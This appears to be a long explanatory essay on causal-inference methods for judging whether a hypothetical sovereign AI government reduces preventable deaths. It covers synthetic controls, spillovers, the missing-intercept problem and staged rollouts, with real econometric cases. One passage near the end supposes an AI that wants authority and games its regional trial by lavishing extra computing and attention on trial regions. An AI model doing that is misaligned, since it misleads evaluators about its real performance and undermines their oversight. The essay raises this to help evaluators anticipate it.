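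The ban on negative weights keeps the synthetic control inside the range of its donors. If every exempted region had a higher toll than the world, no mixture of those regions could match the world's toll, and the analyst would see the failure. Abadie and colleagues show that an ordinary regression is also a weighted average of the donors, but it allows negative weights. It can therefore fit perfectly by extrapolating beyond the data, and analysts rarely compute the weights that would reveal this.

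The reason to expect a past match to continue comes from a model of what drives the outcome. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Donor Set Selection in Synthetic Controls*, give the standard version, which in simplified form is:

outcome of unit i in year t = δₜ + λₜμᵢ + noise

δₜ is a shock that hits everyone equally. λₜ is the strength of some force in that year, such as the price of food, and μᵢ is unit i's sensitivity to it. The common shock cancels because the weights add up to one. If the weighted donors also have the treated unit's sensitivities, they will respond in the same way to whatever the force does next. But the record contains evidence of a sensitivity only if the force varied during it. If cheap machine labour spreads around the time of the handover, nothing in the earlier record would show whether regions A and B respond to it as the rest of the world would.

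### West Germany without reunification

Abadie and colleagues used the method to estimate how much the 1990 reunification cost West Germans. East Germany's income per head was about a third of West Germany's, and the merger happened only once. In the version published in 2015, the synthetic West Germany is 42 per cent Austria, 22 per cent the United States, 16 per cent Japan, 11 per cent Switzerland and 9 per cent the Netherlands (weights reprinted in Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2025, *Supplementary Appendix to Erratum*). Eleven other rich countries in the donor pool get no weight. Income per head in the 1980s averaged 15,809 dollars in the real country and 15,802 in the synthetic one. Inflation fits less well, at 2.6 per cent in the real country and 3.5 in the synthetic one, because West Germany had the lowest inflation in the sample and no average of the others could be that low.

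The real and synthetic income series stay close together for thirty years and diverge from 1992. In the 2011 draft, which had one more donor and somewhat different weights, the estimated loss averages about 1,400 dollars per person a year from 1990 to 2003, or 7 per cent of 1990 income. By 2003 the synthetic country was about 11 per cent richer than the real one. *Erratum* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2025) corrects a labelling error in the published article, whose incomes are in current dollars, not 2002 dollars. Inflation therefore widens the later dollar gaps. When Abadie and colleagues removed inflation before fitting, the weights hardly changed.

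The three European donors all border Germany, and together they have 62 per cent of the weight. If reunification also hurt their economies, the synthetic country is too poor and the estimated loss is too small, as Abadie and colleagues point out. A 2 per cent loss of income in each of the three would lower the synthetic country's income by about 1.2 per cent. If reunified Germany instead bought more of its neighbours' exports, the synthetic country would be too rich and the estimated loss too large. It is hard to avoid these errors by choosing other donors, because the countries most like the treated one are often those that trade with it most.

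### Pretending that the donors were treated

A gap between a country and its synthetic version could also be due to chance. To see how large such gaps usually are, Abadie and colleagues treat each donor country in turn as if it had gone through reunification, build a synthetic version of it from the other countries, and measure the gap after 1990. Some of these placebo gaps were large because the synthetic version had matched poorly even before 1990. Switzerland was the richest country for most of that earlier period, so no average of the others could be as rich, and in the 2011 draft its synthetic version was simply the United States. Abadie and colleagues therefore divide each country's typical gap after 1990 by its typical gap before, and West Germany had the highest ratio.

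The p-value is the share of all units, including the treated one, whose ratio is at least as high as that of the treated unit. With J donors there are J + 1 units, and the treated unit always counts itself, so:

smallest possible p-value = 1/(J + 1)

With sixteen donors, the smallest possible p-value is 1/17, or 0.059, so the West German result could not have passed the usual 5 per cent threshold however large the effect of reunification. With the three exempted regions in the invented example, the minimum is 0.25, and reaching 0.05 would take nineteen. With no donors, the p-value is 1 whatever the result, so there is no test.

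The choice of donor pool also affects the result. The 2011 draft leaves out Finland and Sweden because of their financial crises in the early 1990s, and Ireland because of its boom. Francis (2025), in *A Replication of "Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method"*, objects that removing countries that did badly in the 1990s may exaggerate the German loss. According to the draft, the three countries would have received zero weight anyway. Leaving them out would then not change the estimated loss, but it would still affect the placebo test, which includes every donor, even those with no weight in the synthetic Germany. Finland and Sweden would probably have shown large gaps in that test, making West Germany look less exceptional. An evaluator of a sovereign AI should therefore choose the donor regions and the measure of deaths before the handover.

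### Matches that come from luck

Abadie and colleagues regard a long match as good evidence, since only units with similar underlying causes should follow the same path for decades. Liu and Xu (2026) explain in *The Harmonic Synthetic Control Method* that this reasoning fails when each unit's outcome contains permanent shocks of its own, as in the random walk from the previous section. Two unrelated units can then drift in parallel for a long time by chance. The algorithm selects donors whose drift happened to resemble the treated unit's, and their paths separate once the matching period ends. More years of data do not prevent this, because they average out short-lived noise but do not shrink chance correlations between random walks.

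Analysts can match yearly changes instead of levels, which removes most false matches but also discards slow movements that the units really share. Liu and Xu propose a compromise in which the donors account for part of the treated unit's path and a forecast extends the slow drift that remains. They choose how much to leave to the forecast by running trial forecasts within the period before the policy. When they applied this method to Hong Kong's income after its return to China in 1997, an intermediate split did better in the trials than either extreme.

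Several mixtures may also fit equally well. Suppose the invented example also had a region D, with 240 deaths per 100,000 ten years before the handover, 200 at the handover and 190 five years later. D alone would match the governed world up to the handover as perfectly as the mixture of A and B does, but the AI's estimated effect would be −40 instead of −15, or 4 million deaths prevented instead of 1.5 million. Zhang, Chung and Talebpour (2026), in *Graph-Regularized Synthetic Control for Stable Counterfactual Estimation under Donor Redundancy*, prove that the weights are not unique when donors can replace one another in this way. Their remedy gives similar weights to donors with similar histories, which makes the answer more stable but introduces errors if those donors should not have had similar weights.

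The German study had a related ambiguity. *Comparative politics and the synthetic control method revisited* (2018) reports that some of the study's results changed with the software or the order of the variables in the file, because the procedure did not determine the weights vₘ uniquely. The difference was negligible for the main estimate but substantial for several robustness checks.

More donors would allow a smaller p-value, but they would also make a chance match more likely. An evaluator with nineteen exempted regions and twenty annual figures would have enough donors for the placebo test but very little protection against a coincidental match.

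### Possible donors in a governed world

An exempted region is a place that the AI leaves alone, either by choice or because the terms of the handover require it. To use these regions as donors, an evaluator has to assume that the AI's rule elsewhere doesn't affect them, although trade and epidemics would still cross their borders. The evaluator also has to assume that some mixture of them resembles the world. If only rich islands obtain exemptions, their tolls will all be too low for any mixture to match the world's.

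Earlier periods could be donors too. The evaluator would look for stretches of history that resembled the twenty years before the handover, weight them to match, and average what happened in the five years after each. The advantage is that the AI's rule can't have affected events that were over before anyone planned it. But the evaluator has to assume that civilization would have responded then as it would now. Three hundred years of records contain only twelve separate twenty-five-year stretches, and hospitals, antibiotics and computers are missing from most of them. If the toll per head at the handover is the lowest in history, every earlier period had a higher one, so no weighted average can match it, just as none could match West German inflation. The evaluator could avoid this problem by matching the rate of decline instead, but would then also have to assume that an equal fall is as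 likely from a low level as from a high one. Past periods also didn't go through the pandemic of year three, so they lack the advantage that present-day donors have over forecasts.

The remaining possibility is to use an outcome that the AI cannot affect, such as earthquakes. If preventable deaths used to rise by a predictable amount after a strong earthquake, an evaluator could use seismograph readings to estimate how many of the later deaths would have happened anyway. This works only if the AI cannot influence the readings and the old relation between readings and deaths would have continued without the AI. Few outcomes meet both conditions and also explain much of the death toll. Earthquakes and solar activity are beyond the AI's reach, at least for now, but they account for only a small share of deaths. An evaluator can use such a series to correct for a particular natural misfortune,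 but not to estimate what human governments would have done.

Of these candidates, only exempted regions cover the same years as the governed world and can be measured on the same outcome. Their weakness is spillovers, so the method's value depends on how much an evaluator can learn from donors that are themselves affected by the AI's governance.

### What comparisons measure when donors are affected

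The simplest comparison between treated and untreated units is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the untreated group from the change in the treated group. In the invented example, the toll fell by 50 per 100,000 in the governed world and by an average of 35 in regions A and B:

(150 − 200) − (165 − 200) = −50 + 35 = −15

Mealli and Viviens (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference*, work out what this number measures if the policy may have affected anyone. They assume that both groups would have changed by the same amount had there been no policy at all, and that nobody reacted before it began. The result is then:

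difference-in-differences = effect on the treated group − average spillover on the untreated group

We can't recover the sign of either effect from the difference between them. A result of zero could mean that the AI had no effect on either group, helped both equally, or harmed both equally. The −15 in the example means only that AI rule was better for the governed world than for the exempted regions. It may have prevented deaths in both, caused deaths in both, or prevented them in the governed world and caused them in the exempted regions.

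Wei (2026), in *Learning about Treatment Effects in Panels under Unknown Interference*, extends the result to synthetic controls with many donors. Let τ be the policy's effect on the treated unit and sₖ its spillover on donor k. If the weighted donors would have matched the treated unit in the absence of the policy, the observed gap is the effect minus a weighted average of the spillovers. Now add the same amount δ to the effect and to every spillover:

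observed gap = τ − Σₖ wₖsₖ

(τ + δ) − Σₖ wₖ(sₖ + δ) = τ − Σₖ wₖsₖ + δ(1 − Σₖ wₖ) = τ − Σₖ wₖsₖ

The δ disappears because the weights add up to one, and it disappears for every choice of weights. In the invented example, all of the following worlds produce the observed gap of −15:

| Effect on the governed world | Spillover on A and B | What would have happened |
|---|---|---|
| −30 | −15 | The AI prevents deaths everywhere, but half as many per head in the exempted regions |
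| −15 | 0 | The exempted regions feel nothing |
| 0 | +15 | The AI helps nobody and draws doctors away from the exempted regions |
| +10 | +25 | The AI's rule costs lives everywhere |

If the top row is correct, the synthetic control agrees with the forecast-based estimate, which is also −30 per 100,000. But the forecast may have been wrong instead, and comparing the two estimates can't show which is the case.

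Adding donors helps only to estimate how spillovers differ between them. Suppose two mixtures of A and B would both have matched the governed world without the AI. Subtracting one mixture's equation from the other's then gives the difference between the spillovers on A and on B. Wei stresses that this result comes from assuming both matches would have lasted, not from extra data. Adding more mixtures does not identify how much the AI raised or lowered the toll in every region alike. Estimating that common component of its effect takes evidence other than comparisons between regions.

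### Turning limits on spillovers into limits on the effect

An evaluator who can't measure the spillovers may still be able to put bounds on them. In the example, τ equals −15 plus the average spillover. If nobody believes that the AI could have lowered the toll in an exempted region by more than 20 per 100,000, or raised it by more than 5, the effect must lie between −35 and −10. This range is called the identified set, and it contains every effect size compatible with the data and the stated assumptions. It is wide, but it rules out the possibility that the AI raised the toll. If the spillover could have raised the toll in an exempted region by as much as 20, the set runs from −35 to +5, and the sign of the effect is unknown.

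Some restrictions bound the effect on only one side. If we assume that the exempted regions can only have benefited, the effect is −15 or better, with no limit on how much better. Wei proves that, under the usual linear restrictions, the identified set is always an interval, a half-line or the whole number line. It is an interval if the restrictions prevent the effect and all the spillovers from rising together and also from falling together. It is a half-line if they prevent only one of these, and the whole line if they prevent neither, as when they only compare donors with one another.

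Wei also drops the assumption that the match would have been perfect without the policy. For every possible set of weights, the gap that would have opened anyway can be as large as:

L × average size of the yearly gaps before the policy

The gaps are differences between the treated unit's changes and the weighted donors' changes. Setting L to 1 assumes that, without the policy, the match would have been no worse afterwards than it was on average before. The same effect and the same spillovers must satisfy this rule for every mixture of donors. The rule allows little mismatch afterwards for a mixture that matched closely before the policy, so such a mixture narrows the set a great deal. In one simulation where the donors' mismatches nearly cancelled out, using all mixtures instead of one donor at a time made the set 86 per cent narrower.

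Nobody can estimate L, because it concerns a gap in the world without the policy. Wei suggests gauging it by leaving out one earlier year at a time and seeing how large L would have had to be to cover that year. The rule follows from the model of common forces if the forces acting after the policy are combinations of those that acted before it. That would be a strong assumption if the handover came during a rapid transition to machine labour. The rule also gives no allowance to a mixture that matched perfectly, although Liu and Xu show that a perfect match can be luck. Wei describes a version with a minimum allowance, which would make the set wider.

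### The Arizona employment law

Wei applies the method to an Arizona law that, from January 2008, required employers to check electronically whether new employees had the right to work. In 2014, Bohn, Lofstrom and Raphael had used a synthetic control to estimate that the share of Hispanic noncitizens in the state's population, a rough measure of unauthorised immigration, fell by 1.5 percentage points. The placebo p-value was 0.021. But migrants who avoided Arizona may have settled in the states used as donors.

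Wei's donor pool contains 45 states and the District of Columbia, and leaves out four states with similar laws. With 46 donors, the smallest possible p-value is 1/47, or 0.021, so a p-value like the original one is the strongest result this test can give. Such a p-value is evidence that Arizona's path was unusual, but it doesn't show how much of the gap came from changes in the other states.

Wei assumes a limit on the total spillover, which is the sum of the changes that the law caused in all the donor states, counting rises and falls alike and scaling each by the state's population. In the main analysis, the limit is twice the number of Hispanic noncitizens who would have lived in Arizona without the law. The outcome data come from a household survey, so the ranges below also allow for sampling error at the 95 per cent level.

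| L | Effects that the test does not reject, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | −4.19 to +0.17 |
| 2 | −4.66 to +0.64 |
| 3 | −5.13 to +1.05 |

Every range includes both zero and the original estimate of −1.5, so the sign of the law's effect remains unresolved. This holds even when L is 1, which is stricter than Wei's yardsticks of about 1.5 to 2.7. It also holds when the limit on spillovers is halved or doubled. With L at 2, moving from the tightest spillover limit to the loosest widens the range by only 16 per cent, from 5.03 to 5.83 points.

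Much of the uncertainty seems to come from sampling error in the survey. Wei ran simulations that kept Arizona's figures for the years after the law but varied how well the donors had matched before it. In one design, the identified set without sampling error ran from −3.37 to −1.07 points, entirely below zero. Sampling error of the size found in the real survey raised the set's typical width from 2.3 to 5.9 points. A larger survey might have settled the sign of the effect, if the assumptions about spillovers and matching were right.

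An evaluator of a sovereign AI could count every death instead of surveying households, and so avoid most of the sampling error. Limiting the spillovers would be much harder than in Arizona. The migrants whom Arizona could have diverted were few compared with the population of all the other states, which keeps the average spillover small. But if exempted regions held 1 per cent of the world's people, and one in a thousand of the people under the AI's rule moved there, the regions' population would grow by about a tenth. Inspectors could count the migrants and medicines that crossed the border, and set limits on those spillovers. They could not count in the same way the hospitals that an exempted government built, or the weapons it bought instead, in response to having the AI as a neighbour.

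## Starting in some regions and scaling up

A cautious civilization could first place a few regions under the AI's authority, compare them with the rest for some years, and extend that authority only if the governed regions did better. This reverses the order in the last section, where the exempted regions are those left after the AI has taken charge of everywhere else. Starting small helps an evaluator because a lottery can decide which regions go first, most of the world keeps its human governments in the meantime, and a shock such as a pandemic affects both groups.

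A regional trial measures how regions governed by the AI fare relative to other regions while both exist. Expanding the AI's rule to every region leaves none outside it, so the effect of expansion can differ from the trial's result in size and even in sign.

### The missing intercept

Economists face this problem whenever they use regional data to study a national policy. *From Cross-section to Aggregates*, a set of lecture slides on macroeconomics, puts it in one equation, which carries over to the AI with little change:

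yᵢ = α + βxᵢ + γX + εᵢ

Here yᵢ is the toll of preventable deaths in region i, and xᵢ is 1 if the AI governs that region and 0 otherwise. X is the average of x over all regions, so with regions of equal population it is the share of the world that the AI governs. α is the toll when the AI governs no region. β is the effect on a region of being governed by the AI, and γ is the effect that worldwide AI rule would have on every region, whoever governs it. εᵢ is the effect of other influences on a single region, and it averages zero.

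Suppose a lottery has picked the governed regions, so that εᵢ averages about zero in both groups. Then:

average toll in governed regions = α + β + γX

average toll in ungoverned regions = α + γX

difference = β

Worldwide adoption raises every xᵢ, and therefore X, from 0 to 1. The toll goes from α to α + β + γ, so the total effect is β + γ, of which the trial recovers only β.

In any one year, γX is the same number in every region, so a regression on regional data absorbs it into the intercept. The analyst sees an intercept of α + γX but can't separate the two parts. Economists call this the missing intercept problem. The γ part is the common component of the AI's effect. Wei derived the same gap for synthetic controls, and adding regions or measuring deaths more precisely doesn't close it here either.

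The common component can have either sign. If the AI develops a cheap medicine in one region and sells it everywhere, γ is negative, meaning fewer deaths. If it hires doctors away from neighbouring regions, γ is positive.

### Two regions, one gap

Suppose a world has two equally populous regions, and the AI governs one of them for five years. At the end, 8 million people a year die of preventable causes in the governed region and 9 million in the other. The gap, and so β, is −1 million deaths a year. The AI's effect depends on how many preventable deaths both regions would have had without it, which nobody has observed.

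| Toll in each region without the AI | Effect on the governed region | Effect on the other region | γ | Effect per region of governing both (β + γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million | −1 million | 0 | 0 | −1 million |
| 8 million | 0 | +1 million | +2 million | +1 million |
| 10 million | −2 million | −1 million | −2 million | −3 million |

If both regions would have reached 9 million deaths a year without the AI, the AI helped the region it governs and didn't affect the other, so the trial's result carries over to the whole world. If both would have reached 8 million, the AI did nothing for its own region and harmed its neighbour, perhaps by building factories whose smoke drifts across the border. Once it governs both regions, each breathes the other's smoke and both end at 9 million. An evaluator who relied on the gap between the regions would have recommended a policy that kills a million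 more people a year in each. If both would have reached 10 million, the AI helped both, and the gap understates what it could do for the world by two thirds.

Both regions might also have reached 8.5 million without the AI. In that case, the AI saved half a million lives in its own region and caused half a million deaths in the other, as could happen if it had only moved doctors from the other region to its own. If so, governing both regions would achieve nothing, because there would be no other region to take doctors from.

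These projections assume that the common component grows in proportion to X, so that going from half the world to all of it doubles the spillover. Real spillovers may level off or accelerate, and a trial at a single value of X can't show which.

An evaluator has to know α to choose between the rows. This is the missing outcome Y(0), and the obvious way to estimate it is to forecast it from the years before the trial. But the margin found earlier for a forecast five years ahead was 2.5 million, which is too wide to distinguish 8 million from 10 million. Randomizing the regions makes the estimate of β very credible, but the estimate of β + γ is still as weak as the forecast.

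### Local and national effects in real economies

The best-known number that depends on this step is Autor, Dorn and Hanson's 2013 estimate that Chinese import competition explained one quarter of the decline in American manufacturing employment over the period they studied. According to *From Cross-section to Aggregates*, they reached that figure by estimating a coefficient from regional data and multiplying it by the total penetration of Chinese imports. The multiplication requires strong assumptions, because regional data measure only how much more employment fell in exposed places than in sheltered ones. The national loss was smaller than the calculation implies if workers and orders moved from exposed to sheltered places, and larger if exposed places cut their purchases from everywhere else.

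*When Regional Isn't Aggregate* estimates both the local and the national effect of government transfers, using a series of changes in US Social Security payments and data on personal income by state. Its national multiplier, the rise in income for each extra dollar of transfers, is positive but roughly half the local one. Anyone who scaled up the local figure would therefore have overestimated the national benefit by a factor of about two. In the notation above, γ has the opposite sign to β and about half its size.

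One possible reason is that regions share a central bank. *Estimating the Missing Intercept* (Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman, 2025) uses a model in which regions don't trade with each other. An extra dollar of government spending in a region raises output there by a dollar. But higher spending across the country also raises inflation, the central bank responds with higher interest rates, and consumption falls in every region. The national multiplier is therefore between zero and one. Since the interest rate is the same everywhere, comparing regions can't reveal its effect.

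Markets can even reverse the sign. Minton and Mulligan (2024), in *A Market Interpretation of Treatment Effects*, describe an industry such as farming in which some producers become more productive. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a 10 per cent larger harvest lowers the price by 20 per cent. If one farm in ten raises its output by 10 per cent, the total harvest grows by 1 per cent and the price drops by 2 per cent. The improved farms earn about 8 per cent more than before and the others 2 per cent less, so the improvement looks excellent. If every farm makes it, each sells 10 per cent more at a price 20 per cent lower and loses 12 per cent of its revenue. (Consumers gain, which is a reminder that the choice of outcome matters here too.)

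Limiting the trial to a few towns does not avoid the problem. Minton and Mulligan show that as the treated share shrinks, so does the spillover on the untreated group. The comparison then accurately measures the policy's effect on a few places but stops providing information about its effect on all of them. In the two-region example with γ at +2 million, an AI that governed 1 per cent of the world's people would add only 20,000 deaths a year to each region's 8 million, too few for any statistical office to notice. The trial would appear free of spillovers, and the harm would come as the AI's authority grew.

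### Borrowing the common component from another event

*From Cross-section to Aggregates* ends with the guess that the missing intercept problem has no general solution and that each application will need its own extra assumptions. One approach is to look for another event whose common component economists have already measured.

Wolf (2023), in *The Missing Intercept*, does this for policies that change household spending, such as the cheques that the US government sent to households in 2008. Surveys can show how much more the recipients spent when a cheque arrived. They can't show how that spending then affected prices, wages and jobs for everybody. But governments also buy things, and economists have long records of how whole economies respond when government purchases rise. If a dollar of demand has the same repercussions whether a household or a government spends it, those records supply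 the missing part:

total effect on consumption = direct effect of the cheques + response of consumption to a matching rise in government purchases

For the match to hold, the rise in purchases must produce the same path of total demand, be financed by the same path of future taxes, and occur in the same economic environment, for instance with the central bank reacting in the same way. Such a match exists in Wolf's model only if households and government buy the same goods and borrow at the same interest rate, and if people's willingness to work responds in the same way to both kinds of spending.

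Wolf thinks the evidence points to a multiplier of about one for short-lived government purchases financed by borrowing. Output then rises by as much as the government buys, and private consumption doesn't change. The second term in the sum is therefore close to zero, so the national effect of the cheques is close to the effect measured among households. If the multiplier were 0.7, each 100 dollars of direct spending would raise national consumption by only 70 dollars.

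Wolf also simulated economies that break the assumptions. In most of the plausible cases, the method overstates the total because government purchases crowd out less private spending than the cheques would. Its estimate is best read as an upper limit, which is close to the true total when the spending is brief and little of it goes on imports.

Applied to a sovereign AI, the method would need a past event that affected every region through the same channels as worldwide AI rule. Such an event may exist for a narrow channel. If the AI would buy a great deal of medicine, an earlier worldwide surge in medicine purchases could indicate how far prices would rise for everyone. That surge would need to have lasted as long as the AI's buying and been paid for in the same way. It would also need to have happened in a similar environment, which would be hard to find if the handover came while machines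 were replacing most labour. No earlier event could show the effect of a single authority making the world's decisions.

### Recognising a national shock by its regional pattern

Matthes and colleagues instead estimate local and national effects together from one panel of regional data. In their example, when the US government spends more on the military, local spending rises more in Virginia than in Wisconsin, and comparing the two states gives the local multiplier. A national spending shock therefore raises Virginia's spending relative to Wisconsin's by a known amount, and raises its relative output by that amount times the local multiplier. Where this pattern appears in the data, the analyst can infer that a shock occurred and how large it was, then check how national output moved after each shock.

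The method adds two assumptions to those of the regional comparison. The underlying shocks must be uncorrelated, and a few common forces, including the spending shock, must explain how regions move together. Matthes and colleagues treat the regional estimates as informative but fallible, so the national data can revise them.

The method gave very different results when applied to two existing studies. With annual data on government spending by state, it identified the spending shocks sharply but revealed relatively little about the national multiplier. With quarterly data on stock market wealth by county, it found large and significant effects on national employment and the total wage bill. The richness of the data seems to explain much of the difference.

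The last step works because government spending and share prices rise and fall repeatedly, which gives many shocks to average over. A single handover to the AI would be only one shock, and its effects would be mixed up with those of everything else that happened in the world that year. For the step to work with world data, the AI's authority would have to expand and contract many times, by amounts that differed between regions in a known way.

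### Varying the share that the AI governs

Experimenters can also create the missing variation themselves. γX can't be separated from the intercept when X is the same for everyone, but if the world consisted of several separate areas, each could have its own value of X. A trial of this kind uses one lottery to set the share of people in each area who get the policy, and another to choose who they are. Hudgens and Halloran analysed such designs in 2008 for settings in which effects spread within areas but not between them.

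Suppose there are six sealed-off continents, each divided into many regions like those in the example. A lottery gives the AI no regions to govern in two of the continents, half the regions in another two, and all the regions in the last two.

| Share of the continent governed | Toll in governed regions | Toll in ungoverned regions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 million |
| Half | 8 million | 9 million |
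| All | 7 million | – |

The half-governed continents show the same gap of −1 million. The evaluator can now get α from the ungoverned continents and see that the AI helped both kinds of region. Comparing fully governed with ungoverned continents gives the total effect of −3 million without assuming that spillovers grow in proportion to X.

Crépon and co-authors (2013) varied the treated share in this way to study help for unemployed job seekers in France. Minton and Mulligan cite the study's finding that losses to people who did not get help can offset the gains to those who did, because the helped job seekers displaced the others. As in the doctors example, a trial that compared only helped and unhelped people in the same towns would have counted both the gain and the displacement as benefits.

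At world scale the difficulty lies in the words "sealed-off". An actual continent shares medicines, grain prices, infections and military threats with the rest, so the equation needs another term:

yᵢ = α + βxᵢ + γ(share of i's continent governed) + δ(share of the world governed) + εᵢ

Varying the share by continent recovers β + γ but misses δ, which is the same on every continent. Using smaller areas would shift more of the effect from γ to δ. Minton and Mulligan argue that if spillovers pass through a market without friction, comparisons between treated and untreated participants may contain no information about treating everyone, however large the experiment. The design is therefore most useful for effects that stay mostly local, such as those of local policing or hospital management, and least useful for scientific discoveries, world prices and war.

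### When the trial is not the policy

So far we have treated β as a fixed number that a good trial can measure. But it may depend on the scale of the policy, because the people who carry out a trial and the people who might resist it behave differently when the policy covers the whole country.

*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) documents a case of this. Earlier trials in Kenya and India had found that pupils learn more when schools hire extra teachers on short contracts, outside the civil service. The Kenyan government planned to do this nationally and agreed to a randomized pilot in 192 state primary schools across all eight provinces. The researchers assigned 64 schools to receive a contract teacher through the charity World Vision, 64 to receive one through the Ministry of Education, and 64 to receive none. Both programmes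 used the same contract terms, and the pilot ran from June 2010 to October 2011.

World Vision's teachers raised test scores in English and mathematics by 0.18 standard deviations. The ministry's teachers raised them by 0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Without adjusting for schools' earlier scores, this difference almost disappears. The gains are then 0.15 and 0.12, and neither is significant. The ministry's schools had by chance started with somewhat higher scores, so Bold and colleagues argue that the adjusted figures are better. That is reasonable, but relying on the adjustment makes the result less secure than the design alone would suggest.

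The ministry started the national programme without waiting for the pilot's results. In October 2010, four months after the pilot began, it hired 18,000 contract teachers, nearly one for every state primary school. The teachers' union organised against the scheme and demanded permanent posts at union wages, and in September 2011 the government made the 18,000 permanent. Bold and colleagues find tentative evidence that the dispute also weakened the incentives of the ministry's teachers in the pilot, even though no union agreement covered them. A teacher who expects a permanent job has less reason to fear a contract that depends on performance. This effect would explain why a policy that worked in small trials faltered once people knew it was about to become national. Late salaries in the ministry's schools probably did further damage.

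The expansion also changed the comparison group. By the end of the pilot, the 64 schools that were supposed to have no contract teacher had received about one national contract teacher for every two schools. The pilot was by then measuring the effect of an additional contract teacher in a country where they were becoming common.

The largest gains in the pilot, about 0.4 standard deviations, came in schools that combined higher pay with training for the parents' committees that supervised the teachers. The national programme also dropped this training. The pilot schools that most resembled the national version showed no gain, although there were only eight of them. Nobody has test results for the 18,000 teachers, so the effect of the policy Kenya adopted is unknown.

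A trial of a sovereign AI in a few regions could face the same kind of change. Other governments may tolerate the AI while it runs a small territory, then arm themselves once it is likely to run theirs. The trial would then have estimated β before those governments began to resist.

### Six hundred Chinese experiments

China has tested policies region by region for longer and on a larger scale than any other country. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) examines how well the country learned from these tests. It uses 19,812 government documents from 1980 to 2020 to identify 633 policy experiments launched by 98 central ministries and commissions. Of these experiments, 53.9 per cent became national policy.

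China's official guidance asks for representative trial sites, but in 80.7 per cent of its policy experiments the chosen places were richer than those left out. For example, carbon trading began in 2011 in five cities and two provinces, all among the most developed in the country, and went national a decade later after that single round of trials. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of this bias to officials' career interests. Taking part in a successful experiment was associated with a 22.3 per cent higher chance of promotion for local leaders, and leaders with more to gain took part more often. When a new minister had once worked in a province, that province received 28.8 per cent more of the ministry's experiments.

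Local leaders also tried harder than usual during trials. Wang and Yang measured this by comparing a county's spending in the policy area under trial with its spending in other areas, and with spending in other counties and other years. Counties spent about 5 per cent more in the relevant area during a trial, especially where their leaders faced strong promotion incentives. Counties that adopted the same policies when they became national made no such increase. The trial results therefore reflected both the policy and extra effort that was missing from the national rollout.

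The central government could have corrected for all this, but it seems not to have done so fully. Wang and Yang studied trial counties that received windfalls from land sales, using only the part of that income explained by land slope and interest rates. These windfalls are not evidence that a policy works, yet policies were more likely to become national if the counties testing them had received them. After the rollout, places that resembled the trial sites benefited most.

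Suppose the AI's rule cuts preventable deaths by 20 per cent where hospitals are good and by 5 per cent where they are poor, and that 30 per cent of people live near good ones. A trial held only in regions with good hospitals would show a 20 per cent cut, but the cut worldwide would be 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5 = 9.5 per cent, before any spillovers. Choosing the trial regions by lottery from all regions would remove this error.

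Extra effort is harder to remove, because a lottery doesn't affect it. If an AI's future authority depended on the trial, and its goals favoured having that authority, it might act as the ambitious county leaders did. It might devote 10 per cent of its computing capacity to a region with 1 per cent of the world's people, ten times as much per person as it could provide when governing the whole world. Evaluators could cap resources per person at a level the AI could provide worldwide. They would find it much harder to limit its care and attention, or to know how it would behave once no further decision depended on the result.

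### Forecasting the next region to join

In a staged rollout, regions that join early also give regions still deciding evidence about what AI rule is like. *From Control to Treatment* (Shen, 2026) offers a method for using such evidence to estimate how a place that has never had a policy would fare if it adopted it next. This reverses the usual synthetic control, which estimates how a place that adopted a policy would have fared without it.

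The method has four steps:

1. The analyst removes noise from the records by keeping only the strongest patterns that the early regions share.
2. From the years before anyone had the policy, the analyst finds the weights uⱼ that best reproduce the undecided region from the early ones.
3. From the years after the early regions adopted it, the analyst finds the weights sₗ that best predict each region's next value from its recent ones.
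4. The analyst combines the two sets of weights into a forecast.

forecast = Σⱼ Σₗ uⱼ sₗ Yⱼₗ

Yⱼₗ is the outcome of early region j at recent date l. Suppose that before regions A and B joined, an undecided region's death rate always equalled the average of theirs. Under the AI, the rates in A and B have been falling by 5 per cent a year and are now 100 and 60 per 100,000. If the undecided region had already joined, its rate would now be about 80 and should fall to 76 in a year. Forecasting the rates in A and B first, at 95 and 57, and then averaging them also gives 76.

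Shen applied the method to American football in the autumn of 2020, when some teams admitted spectators and others kept their stadiums closed because of COVID-19. Using only information available on the decision date, Shen forecast how opening would affect local case counts in cities with closed stadiums. The forecasts showed no systematic increase, although the timing of the decision may have mattered. An earlier analysis made with hindsight had reached broadly the same conclusion.

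The method's assumptions are hard to meet when it is applied to a government. The traits that make each region respond to events in its own way must stay the same under the AI as under human rule. Some combination of the early regions must reproduce the undecided region, and because Shen's weights may be negative, that combination can extrapolate beyond anything observed. Outcomes under the AI must follow regular patterns such as trends and cycles. The method also assumes that there are no spillovers, so it can't estimate the common component. If the early regions joined when the AI governed a tenth of the world, a forecast based on them describes life under the AI while humans still govern the other nine-tenths.

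That limitation could serve as a warning system. Suppose data from the first regions predict a rate of 76 in each region that joins later, but the actual rate keeps coming out at 85. Either the AI's effect changes as its authority spreads, or something else in the world has changed. The forecast errors alone can't establish which, but if they persist, they would be a good reason to halt the rollout while some regions are still outside it. This warning is available only until the last region joins. After that, data from the early regions can still help to predict life under the AI, but everyone can already observe that, and no region remains to show what life is like without it.

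## Varying the policy over time

Even when the AI governs every region, an evaluator can still observe life without its rule if someone can suspend it. The AI could govern in some years and human institutions in others, and the evaluator would compare the two sets of years, using civilization as its own control.

Doctors sometimes run this kind of trial on a single patient. Someone with chronic pain takes a drug in some weeks and a dummy pill in others, in random order and without knowing which is which. If the pain is reliably lower in the drug weeks, the drug works for that patient. The design suits cases where the condition is stable and the drug leaves the body within days. A drug that permanently cured the patient in the first week would look useless, because the patient would be free of pain in all the later weeks, with or without it.

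Holland's light switch example, which also used one unit twice, depends on assuming that the timing of a policy doesn't matter and that earlier policies don't affect later results. Randomizing the order makes the first assumption much less important. Some weeks are better than others for unrelated reasons, but a random order doesn't systematically put the drug in the better weeks. The second assumption still matters because randomizing doesn't stop one week's treatment from affecting the next.

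### A lottery for each year

In *Time series experiments and causal estimands*, Bojinov and Shephard (2017) worked out how to analyse such experiments without modelling how the outcome changes over time. They used records from a London hedge fund that randomly assigned orders to human traders or computer algorithms to find out which traded more cheaply. The equivalent for civilization would be a lottery at the start of each year to decide whether the AI or human institutions govern that year.

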